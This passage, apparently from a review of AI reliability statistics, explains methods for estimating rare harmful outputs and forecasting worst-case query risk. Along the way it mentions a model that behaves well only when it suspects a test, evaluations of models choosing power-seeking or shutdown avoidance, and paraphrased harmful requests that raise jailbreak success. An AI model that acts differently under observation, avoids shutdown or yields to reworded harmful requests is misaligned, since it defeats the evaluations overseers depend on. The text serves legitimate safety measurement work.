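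Even the assumption that the fix changed nothing can be optimistic, because a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Retraining a language model to refuse one request can alter its answers to others. The old version's record is therefore evidence about the new version only if the developer has reason to think the new version is no worse.

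Zhao and colleagues calculated how the strength of that reason affects the amount of testing required. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that its 90% prior required. If the company is certain that the second version is no less safe, the second version needs no further miles. If the company is 99% confident, the second version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first version's because the company had a direct belief about the first version's safety but can only compare the second version with the first.

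A longer clean record for the old version can even make the new one harder to approve. In the worst case, the company's doubt about the new version is concentrated on the possibility that the old one was almost perfect and the new one is not. Each additional mile the old version drives without a failure makes that possibility more credible.

### Clean operation after release

Deployment can eventually provide far more evidence than any test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method in which a company releases self-driving cars in stages and uses each failure-free stage to justify a stronger prediction for the next.

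Strigini and Povyakalo's theorem might be applied to an AI model deployed in stages. Suppose a developer is 50% confident that failure is impossible and has seen 10,000 uses without a failure. If each stage doubles the total number of uses, the probability of a failure-free stage is at least 83%, and the total reaches 100 million after 14 stages. If each stage increases the total by only 10%, the probability is at least 97%, but reaching 100 million takes 97 stages.

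Staging the release does not change the probability that the model will fail at least once in the 100 million uses, unless the developer stops early or changes something. Its benefit is that if the failure rate is high, the developer will probably find out while few people are using the model.

The three analysts would still disagree after a clean deployment. After 100 million clean uses, the first analyst, who has the uniform prior, would give a 50% probability that the next 100 million will also be clean. The second, who has the Jeffreys prior, would give 71%, and the third would be practically certain. One failure would bring their estimates much closer together, because the third analyst would have to give up the belief that failure is impossible. After exactly one failure in the first 100 million uses, the first and third analysts would give a 25% probability of no failures in the next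 100 million, and the second would give 35%.

These updates assume that the developer would notice a failure. A fatal car crash is hard to miss, but a chatbot user who receives dangerous instructions may have no reason to report them. As with a judge that misses failures, if monitoring catches only one failure in ten, 100 million uses with no observed failure provide about as much evidence as 10 million uses in which every failure would be noticed.

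## How can a failure too rare to turn up in testing be measured?

A test of 10,000 queries that turns up no failures can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10 million from zero, and few developers can afford to test a billion queries. They can instead make the failure happen more often on purpose, then calculate how often it would have happened otherwise. Financial analysts and engineers have long used such methods, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models.

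### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers sample responses from an altered version of the model that fails often, then correct for the alteration. They multiply each failure by a weight:

weight = P(response under the original model) / P(response under the altered model)

If the altered model produces a response 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

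Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can respond to a certain query in only three ways.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Failure A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Failure B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

The query's elicitation probability is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, but the testers don't know this. If they sampled 100 responses from the original model, they would have only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A typical 100 responses from the altered model include failure A 40 times and failure B 20 times. The weights of these failures add up to 40 × 0.0002 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Dividing by the 100 responses gives the correct elicitation probability, 0.0001.

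The testers can calculate the weights without knowing the failure rate. They run both models on each sampled response and multiply the token probabilities, as Nazeri and colleagues did in their tree search.

The method works because the altered model's probabilities cancel. Let *h* be 1 for a failure and 0 for any other response. The average of weight × h over the altered model's responses is

sum of [altered probability × (original probability / altered probability) × h] = sum of [original probability × h]

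The right-hand side is the elicitation probability, so the estimate is correct on average with any altered model that can produce every failure the original can.

A single estimate can still be far from that average. In the example, 100 samples give a standard error of about 9% of the true value, and ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to do as well. In practice, the reduction in sample size is much smaller because responses are long. The weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 gives about 14,000. When weights vary this much, a few responses largely determine the estimate.

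### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Now suppose the original model also produces a failure C, nine times in 10,000 responses. The true elicitation probability is then 0.1%, ten times what it was before. The alteration happens to reduce the rate of C to once in 100,000 responses.

If the testers take 1,000 responses from the altered model, there is a 99% probability that none of them is a C. In that case, they will report an elicitation probability of about one in 10,000, which is ten times too low, with a standard error of only 3%. If they had taken 1,000 responses from the original model, they would have had a 59% probability of seeing C.

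In the remaining 1% of cases, C usually turns up once. Its weight of 90 pushes the estimate to about 9%, roughly 90 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the method is correct on average. But testers who run it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low and looks precise.

Statisticians often check importance sampling by measuring how much the weights vary, since a few very large weights suggest that the estimate is unreliable. That check fails here because the weights for A and B are small and similar. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the failures the sampling method underrepresents most would have the largest weights but are also the least likely to appear in the sample. The observed weights can therefore vary little no matter how large the error is.

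Testers can partly fix this by drawing some of the responses, say 10%, from the original model. No weight can then exceed 10, because the mixture produces every response at least a tenth as often as the original does. In the example, this raises the probability of seeing C in 1,000 responses from 1% to about 9%. The testers would still usually miss C, but a single appearance would no longer badly distort the estimate.

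Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem of an unreliable judge either. Refusals in the example have a weight of 2.5 because the altered model refuses less often than the original. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 responses, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 2.5%.

### Measuring the risk of one query

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 requests for help with wrongdoing that they had also sampled 10,000 times each. For each of their five models, they compared altered versions on a tenth of the requests, then chose one to use on all of them. The alteration must be strong enough to produce more than a few failures, but not so strong that it produces failures the original model would hardly ever write. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples could be enough to estimate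 an elicitation probability of around one in 10,000.

They also estimated how often two of the models flatter users or invent facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. One question is about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

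These comparisons can't confirm much smaller probabilities. A request that fails once in 10,000 samples could have an elicitation probability from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so the benchmark is rough at that level. The comparison by Angell and colleagues included only requests that failed at least once in 10,000 samples. Yet some of their published estimates are far below one in 10,000, such as one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B on a request about xenophobia, and five in a trillion for Phi-4 on another request. If the altered models rarely produced some kind of failure, those figures could be much too low. The high estimates have better support, since ordinary sampling soon produced harmful answers to the paraphrases that the method had rated most dangerous. All these tests used single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering.

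To check estimates of rarer events, testers need events whose probability they can find in another way. Yang and colleagues used artificial events, such as a particular token appearing in a continuation of "Once upon a time". At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token some probability of coming next. The researchers added up these probabilities until the token first appeared or the text ended, then averaged the totals over many runs to get the true probability that the token appears at all. Every run contributes to this average, even if the token never appears in it. The standard error was below 1.5% even for the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion.

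They then trained a separate altered model for each event and used it for importance sampling, without this shortcut. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would need to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million with the same accuracy. That figure includes the computing used to train the altered model. For 50-token continuations, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeats, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million.

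The compute savings were smaller on Gemma-2, a model about 20 times larger, and for more complicated events. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, the method used at best one-eleventh of the compute, including training. For common events, training uses more compute than it saves. For example, one sequence of tokens appeared about once in 400 continuations, and ordinary sampling measured its probability with about one-sixtieth of the compute.

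Yang and colleagues haven't tested the method on realistic failures, because nobody has precise reference probabilities for them. The method also needs a guide, a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. When the event is a single token, the guide is the probability the model gives that token. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, they suggest using a step that every such failure requires, such as issuing the delete command. Including some harmless behaviour in the guide only wastes samples, but leaving out some of the failures can lead to the same kind of underestimate as failure C.

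### Searching for the inputs that cause failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to the inputs instead of the responses. They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with blanks, which gave each problem about 100,000 versions. For each version, they sampled several answers and counted a failure if the majority vote was wrong.

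The failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The search first draws all versions equally often, then in each later round draws more of the names and numbers that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, the testers correct for this by dividing each failure by how many times more often they drew that version than they would have at random. If a fraction would normally appear in one problem in 20 but the search puts it in half of them, each failure involving that fraction counts as a tenth of a failure.

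The testers chose the distribution of inputs themselves, so they can calculate these weights without looking inside the model. The method needs only the model's answers, so Kim and colleagues could use it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as well as on two models with public parameters. They drew between 10% and 50% of the final inputs from the original distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming too large.

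The largest saving was 156-fold, on a problem where a single number accounted for 81% of Gemini's failures. The saving was less than 20-fold for every other combination of model and problem, and less than threefold for many. There was almost no saving on a problem where Gemini failed on 2.6% of versions and the failures were more spread out.

To check the method, Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and counted how many of the 99% confidence intervals contained a reference value from a very large sample. They report results only for settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals did. A developer without a reference value wouldn't know which settings to leave out. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but their precise estimates are mostly for failure rates of one in 10,000 or higher. If a model never failed on a problem, the search had no failures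 to learn from, and they could report only an upper bound on the failure rate of about five in a million.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure in stages. The tester defines a series of events, each more severe than the last and each containing all the later ones, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage before it)

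A probability of one in 10,000 could be the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study needlessly long responses, which waste computing power. One test measured how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, produces at least 6,000 tokens in response to a randomly generated prompt.

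1. They drew 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the responses reached 492 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those responses and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that took a response below 492 tokens. This produced a new group of 1,000, of which a tenth reached 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from the new survivors. A tenth of the next group reached 2,243 tokens.
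4. In the final group, 23.3% of the responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The test took 3,700 prompts, because each group after the first reused 100. With 3,700 ordinary random prompts, the probability of seeing at least one such response would have been 58%, and seeing ten would have taken about 43,000 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues use a procedure that accepts random changes to prompts at rates that preserve the original distribution among the prompts that have reached the current stage. If testers instead edited prompts to make the responses longer, as a red team might, the later groups would no longer represent that distribution. But each later group descends from only 100 surviving prompts, so it provides less information than 1,000 independent prompts would.

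Splitting also needs a score that shows progress towards the failure. Length is a convenient score because a response must pass 1,000 tokens on the way to 6,000. A harmful answer may have no intermediate stages, since a model can refuse one wording and comply fully with a slightly different one. If a rare kind of failure scores no higher than a harmless response until it happens, the early stages will probably discard the prompts that lead to it. The final estimate will then be too low, for much the same reason that importance sampling misses failure C.

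Yang and colleagues found something similar with a rival method that changes a response in small steps, guided by a score. Even with more computation than their own method used, it never produced any of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Eshra and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. They build each prompt from 40 tokens, using random numbers and a separate language model's representations of words, without requiring the tokens to form a sensible request. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the separate model also changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the estimated probability. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another.

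The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With one fixed distribution of prompts, the probability of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The method needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs matched it in each. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

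### Estimating without an example of the failure

Importance sampling and splitting both return an estimate of zero if they never find a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that could give a useful estimate even then. There are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and some users may search harder after release than the red team did.

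The centre, a non-profit research group, is also concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use and do something harmful. Those mistakes could be too rare for a red team to see, but they would still make the model more likely to fail than a harmless one. Even a rough estimate of the probability of failure could expose the deception if it could detect that difference.

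The centre's toy example shows how one might estimate the probability of a failure without observing one. Suppose a program flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 features of the model's internal activity are all present. If each feature is present on one input in 100, and they occur independently, the probability of all 20 occurring together is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody would find such an input by sampling, but it is easy to measure how often each feature occurs.

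The result depends heavily on assuming that the features are independent. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be one in 100 instead. A real method would have to identify which features tend to occur together on the unusual inputs where this matters most.

One of the centre's proposals uses a multivariate bell curve to describe the *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally, at each layer. The method calculates how each layer transforms the curve, then estimates the probability of catastrophe from the final curve. But a curve that fits typical inputs well may fit extreme ones badly, and the centre acknowledges that such approaches had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

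Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and drew each input's tokens independently from a distribution such as English words or Python code. They counted a failure when the model ranked a chosen token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and they selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

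Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the chosen token likely. Their main activation method recorded the activations just before the model chose a token, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead to the rare token even if no real record does. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation methods because developers might be able to use them to train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without first finding an input that causes it.

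The activation method's weakness is that uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. For example, two parts might both take extreme values on the same unusual inputs, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite ones. Their correlation could be zero, but pairing their values at random would give the wrong number of extreme combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this error mostly makes the estimates for rare tokens too high.

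Their alternative applies multilevel splitting to the activations. They start with ordinary activations, keep those that bring the chosen token closest to first place, and make small random changes to these to get a new group. A probability distribution that they fitted to ordinary activations keeps the changes realistic. They repeat this until some activations put the token in first place. This method avoids assuming that the two parts are independent, but it relies on the fitted distribution being correct far from ordinary activations. Some of the altered activations may also be ones that no actual input would produce.

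When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The better choice therefore depends on which error would be worse for the developer. They also found that searching for inputs often failed for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero.

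Activation methods need access to the model's internals, and researchers have checked them only on single tokens in tiny models. A harmful response from a large model can be hundreds of tokens long and take many forms, and no fixed set of activations at one step corresponds to it.

### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe variant of a model, such as a version with less safety training. They can mix the two models' predictions for each next token. Failures become rarer as the original model's share of the mixture rises, so developers can measure the failure rate in mixtures that are mostly the variant, where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original model.

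Suppose, with invented figures, that a mixture fails on a query 10% of the time when the original model's share is 60%, 1% of the time at 70%, and 0.1% at 80%. Each extra ten percentage points divides the failure rate by ten. If this trend continues to 100%, the original model will fail once in 100,000 responses. The trend is a straight line when the failure rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Real measurements on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, also followed a roughly straight line once the failure rate was below 50%.

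The tests on that model used requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100, taken from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The task was to separate the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it would not. Extending the line needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling, and it also did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that an estimate of one in 100,000 is accurate, because estimates that were all ten times too low would produce the same ranking.

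The two models may also fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer once in two million responses and another kind once in 100,000, but the variant gives only the first kind. As the variant's share rises, only the first kind becomes common. Extending the line to the original model then gives an estimate of about one in two million, which is roughly 20 times too low. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, or the error that arises if the line bends before it reaches the original model. Importance sampling at least approaches the right answer as the sample grows, provided the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

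### What each estimate applies to

| Method | Held fixed | Access needed | How far researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling of responses | One query | The model's parameters | Harmful answers to about one in 10,000; single tokens to about one in a billion |
| Importance sampling of inputs, as in Kim and colleagues | A distribution of inputs | Responses only | Maths errors, mostly one in 10,000 or more common |
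| Multilevel splitting of prompts | A distribution of prompts | Responses only, plus a graded score | Four comparisons with ordinary sampling, on length and repetition |
| Activation methods | A distribution of inputs | The model's activations | Single tokens to about one in a billion, in models with up to four layers |
| Path extrapolation | One query | Next-token predictions from the model and a less safe variant | Ranking of harmful requests on one small model |

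A deployment forecast based on estimates for single queries also has to extrapolate from those queries to others. An estimate for a distribution of inputs already averages over queries, but it applies to deployment only if users send a similar mix.

Ordinary sampling can expose some of the worst errors in these estimates. In the example with failure C, importance sampling usually gave an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, which implies about one failure in 10,000 responses from the original model. Those responses would actually contain about ten, which would be very unlikely if the estimate were correct. The same check would not expose an estimate of one in 10 million when the true probability was one in a million, because 10,000 responses would very likely contain no failures at either rate.

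## How can the riskiest of a billion queries be forecast from a few thousand?

A developer who has estimated the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 test queries knows how risky the riskiest of them is. Users will send many more queries, and some will probably be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how much riskier, using the pattern among the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and extending the trend to deeper water.

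### Extreme value theory

The average of many independent draws nearly always follows a bell curve, even if the individual draws do not. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest draw. Under fairly general conditions, its suitably rescaled distribution approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. The tail of the original distribution determines which family.

The *Gumbel* family covers tails that thin out about as fast as an exponential curve, or somewhat faster or slower. The *Fréchet* family covers heavy tails, where extremely large values are rare but still occur. The *reverse-Weibull* family covers tails with an upper limit. The table gives an example of each, with the value that one draw in n exceeds.

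| Family | Example | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential, with an average of 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Fréchet | Pareto, with exponent 3 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| Reverse Weibull | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

Making the event ten times rarer always adds 2.3 to the value under the exponential distribution and multiplies it by 2.15 under the Pareto distribution. The two values are almost equal at one in 100 but differ sevenfold at one in a million, so a forecast from a small sample depends heavily on the assumed distribution family.

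### From test queries to a forecast

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. They use scores because a rising straight line fitted to the probabilities themselves would eventually exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. A score can take any value, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a p of 50% has a score of 0.37, and a p of 99% has a score of 4.6.

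The forecast takes five steps.

1. Draw m test queries at random from a source and estimate each one's elicitation probability, by repeated sampling or a cheaper method.
2. Convert the probabilities into scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the *survival* at each, meaning the share of all queries that score higher. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: ln(survival) = a × score + b.
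5. Find the score at which the line reaches a survival of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

For the last step, ln(1/n) is −ln n, so the line gives

−ln n = a × score + b

score = −(ln n + b) / a

p = exp(−exp(−score))

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues print the second formula with −b in place of +b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the formula with the correct sign.

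The straight line comes from the Gumbel distribution, whose survival at a score x is 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the position and β the spread. At high scores, exp(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, so the survival almost exactly equals it. The logarithm of this approximation is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy, rather than proof, that elicitation scores should have a Gumbel tail. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. However, even a tail in the Gumbel family may not be straight over the range that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tail of the bell curve, which belongs to the family, bends.

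### A worked example

In an invented example, the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at p = 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight on the score scale, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the query becomes ten times rarer.

| Query | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
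| One in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| One in a million | 1.19 | 7% |
| One in a billion | 0.35 | 45% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, none would be likely to fail if the developer sampled it once, yet the line implies that the riskiest of a billion queries would fail nearly half the time. The sign of b matters because, with a at −5.68 and b at −19.5, the misprinted formula would give the one-in-10,000 query a 99% chance of failing instead of 0.2%.

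The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the one-in-1,000 query had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the exponent would shrink by only a sixth with each tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast would fall from 7% to 0.13% for the one-in-a-million query, and from 45% to 2% for the one-in-a-billion query. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores cover only one factor of ten in rarity, from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, so forecasting the one-in-a-billion query means extending the line by six more factors of ten.

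### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to estimate three quantities.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the value that one query in n exceeds, which is in the table's last column. The actual maximum depends on which queries arrive, so even if the one-in-n value were known exactly, n random queries would have a 63% probability of including one that exceeds it.

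*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. It measures the prevalence of queries that routinely cause failures, such as working jailbreaks. The developer forecasts it by finding where the line crosses the threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 2.4 billion has one above 50%.

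*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each of n queries. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a random elicitation probability for each query, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. They then combine these probabilities with the product formula for unequal risks. In the example, a million random queries have a nearly three-in-four probability of producing at least one failure, though the riskiest query probably produces one only about 7% of the time. Most of the aggregate risk comes from the many queries with elicitation probabilities of a few per cent or less.

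### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments small enough to measure. They took the 100,000 queries that a version of Claude had written for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and removed any that already contained the answer's keyword. They split the rest into small test sets and larger "deployment" sets, used the test sets to forecast the risk in the deployment sets, and compared the forecasts with the measured results. For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which newer models have since replaced.

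Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so most of the tests used proxies. One proxy is the probability that the model answers with a particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. Another is the probability of the keyword once the model has written the start of that sentence. This probability is higher and easier to study, but it is relevant only to attackers who can write the beginning of the model's answer for it.

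For comparison, the log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the test scores and forecasts from that. It extrapolates from typical queries, while the tail line uses only the ten riskiest. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Proxy | Average error, tail line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
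| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of it. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Because the probabilities of the fixed sentences were very small, the average error was always below two percentage points.

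The direction of the errors matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The tail line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time. The log-normal method did so 72% of the time, usually by a larger margin. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal method's errors grew as the test got larger. Extra typical queries helped it describe the middle of the distribution, but a modest error in the tail can greatly change the estimated number of dangerous queries.

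In a smaller experiment that came closer to the real question, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest elicitation probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When no test query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

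They also tried the method on ordinary instructions instead of attacks. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that give an assistant its role) for fields such as sales and medicine. With these prompts, Claude answered two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points with the tail line and 12 with the log-normal method. When they averaged the model's choices over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

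In all these tests, the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sample. Jones and colleagues suggest that billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That is true of the distance on the plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the forecast relies on the line staying straight over that whole range. They gave no margins of error for their forecasts, which they list as future work.

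### Why a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the forecast error consists of noise, error from bending of the tail, error from rare kinds of query that the test missed, and a smaller remainder.

The forecast is noisy because the test queries are a random sample. The riskiest of 1,000 queries could be a one-in-300 query or a one-in-5,000 query, but the method always plots it at about one in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, its average rarity is nearer one in 1,800. The method places the other high scores more accurately, so the line tends to rise too steeply and the forecast tends to be too high. When the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the forecast is, on average, what would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the one the developer asked about. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates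 than underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias, but none can remove the scatter between tests.

If the relationship bends, the straight-line forecast will be too high when scores rise more slowly among rarer queries and too low when they rise faster. In the worked example, if the exponent halved at each step beyond one in 1,000 instead of shrinking by a third, the one-in-a-million query would have an elicitation probability of 32%, not 7%.

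If a test misses a kind of high-risk query, the forecast will always be too low. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a particular jailbreak that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% probability of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million would contain about 100. The ten highest test scores then come only from other queries, and they may still lie on a perfectly straight line. No other formula can correct the forecast if the scores of common queries carry no information about the rare kind.

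Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 85,601 real English prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They derived the risk score from the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

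This is good evidence that the method can fail on natural prompts, but a test of 44 prompts is very small. The ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of it, so the line hardly describes a tail. In a related analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, on prompts that WildChat or a moderation program had flagged, Schwarzer and Niekum used larger tests and deployments ten times the size of each test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near an upper limit. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger test will steadily improve the forecast, or that the forecast will overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

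### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues tested 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 times by xAI's Grok-3. Paraphrasing made the request about xenophobic attitudes much riskier for other models besides Llama-3.1-8B. Its riskiest paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from one in 5,000 to 45%.

The highest of 25 uncertain estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so Angell and colleagues checked the result by ordinary sampling. They took 100 requests and drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

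| Model | At least one harmful response, original wording | At least one harmful response, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A developer who tests each request in only one wording is likely to miss its riskiest versions. To forecast the worst query in deployment, the developer has to sample wordings as well as topics.

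Angell and colleagues also made a forecast for unseen queries, without fitting a line. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with elicitation probabilities at or below a threshold τ. If queries arrive independently, then

P(at least one of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F(τ) from a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and its predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%.

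This forecast can't go beyond the riskiest query in the test. For any higher threshold, the estimated F(τ) is exactly 1, and the formula gives a probability of zero however many queries arrive. The random split also made the task easier than forecasting a real deployment. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all of them landed in the 70% used as the deployment set was about one in 7,500, so nearly every request in that set also had a paraphrase in the test. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about new requests.

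The two approaches could be combined. Jones and colleagues had to use fixed sentences as proxies for real harmful answers, which took too much compute to measure. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates, which need less compute, could replace those proxies. Extrapolating beyond the test would still depend on a straight tail.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works. At each training step, they randomly split a large collection of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the error. They also block any adjustment to a query's score that would raise its risk, and penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

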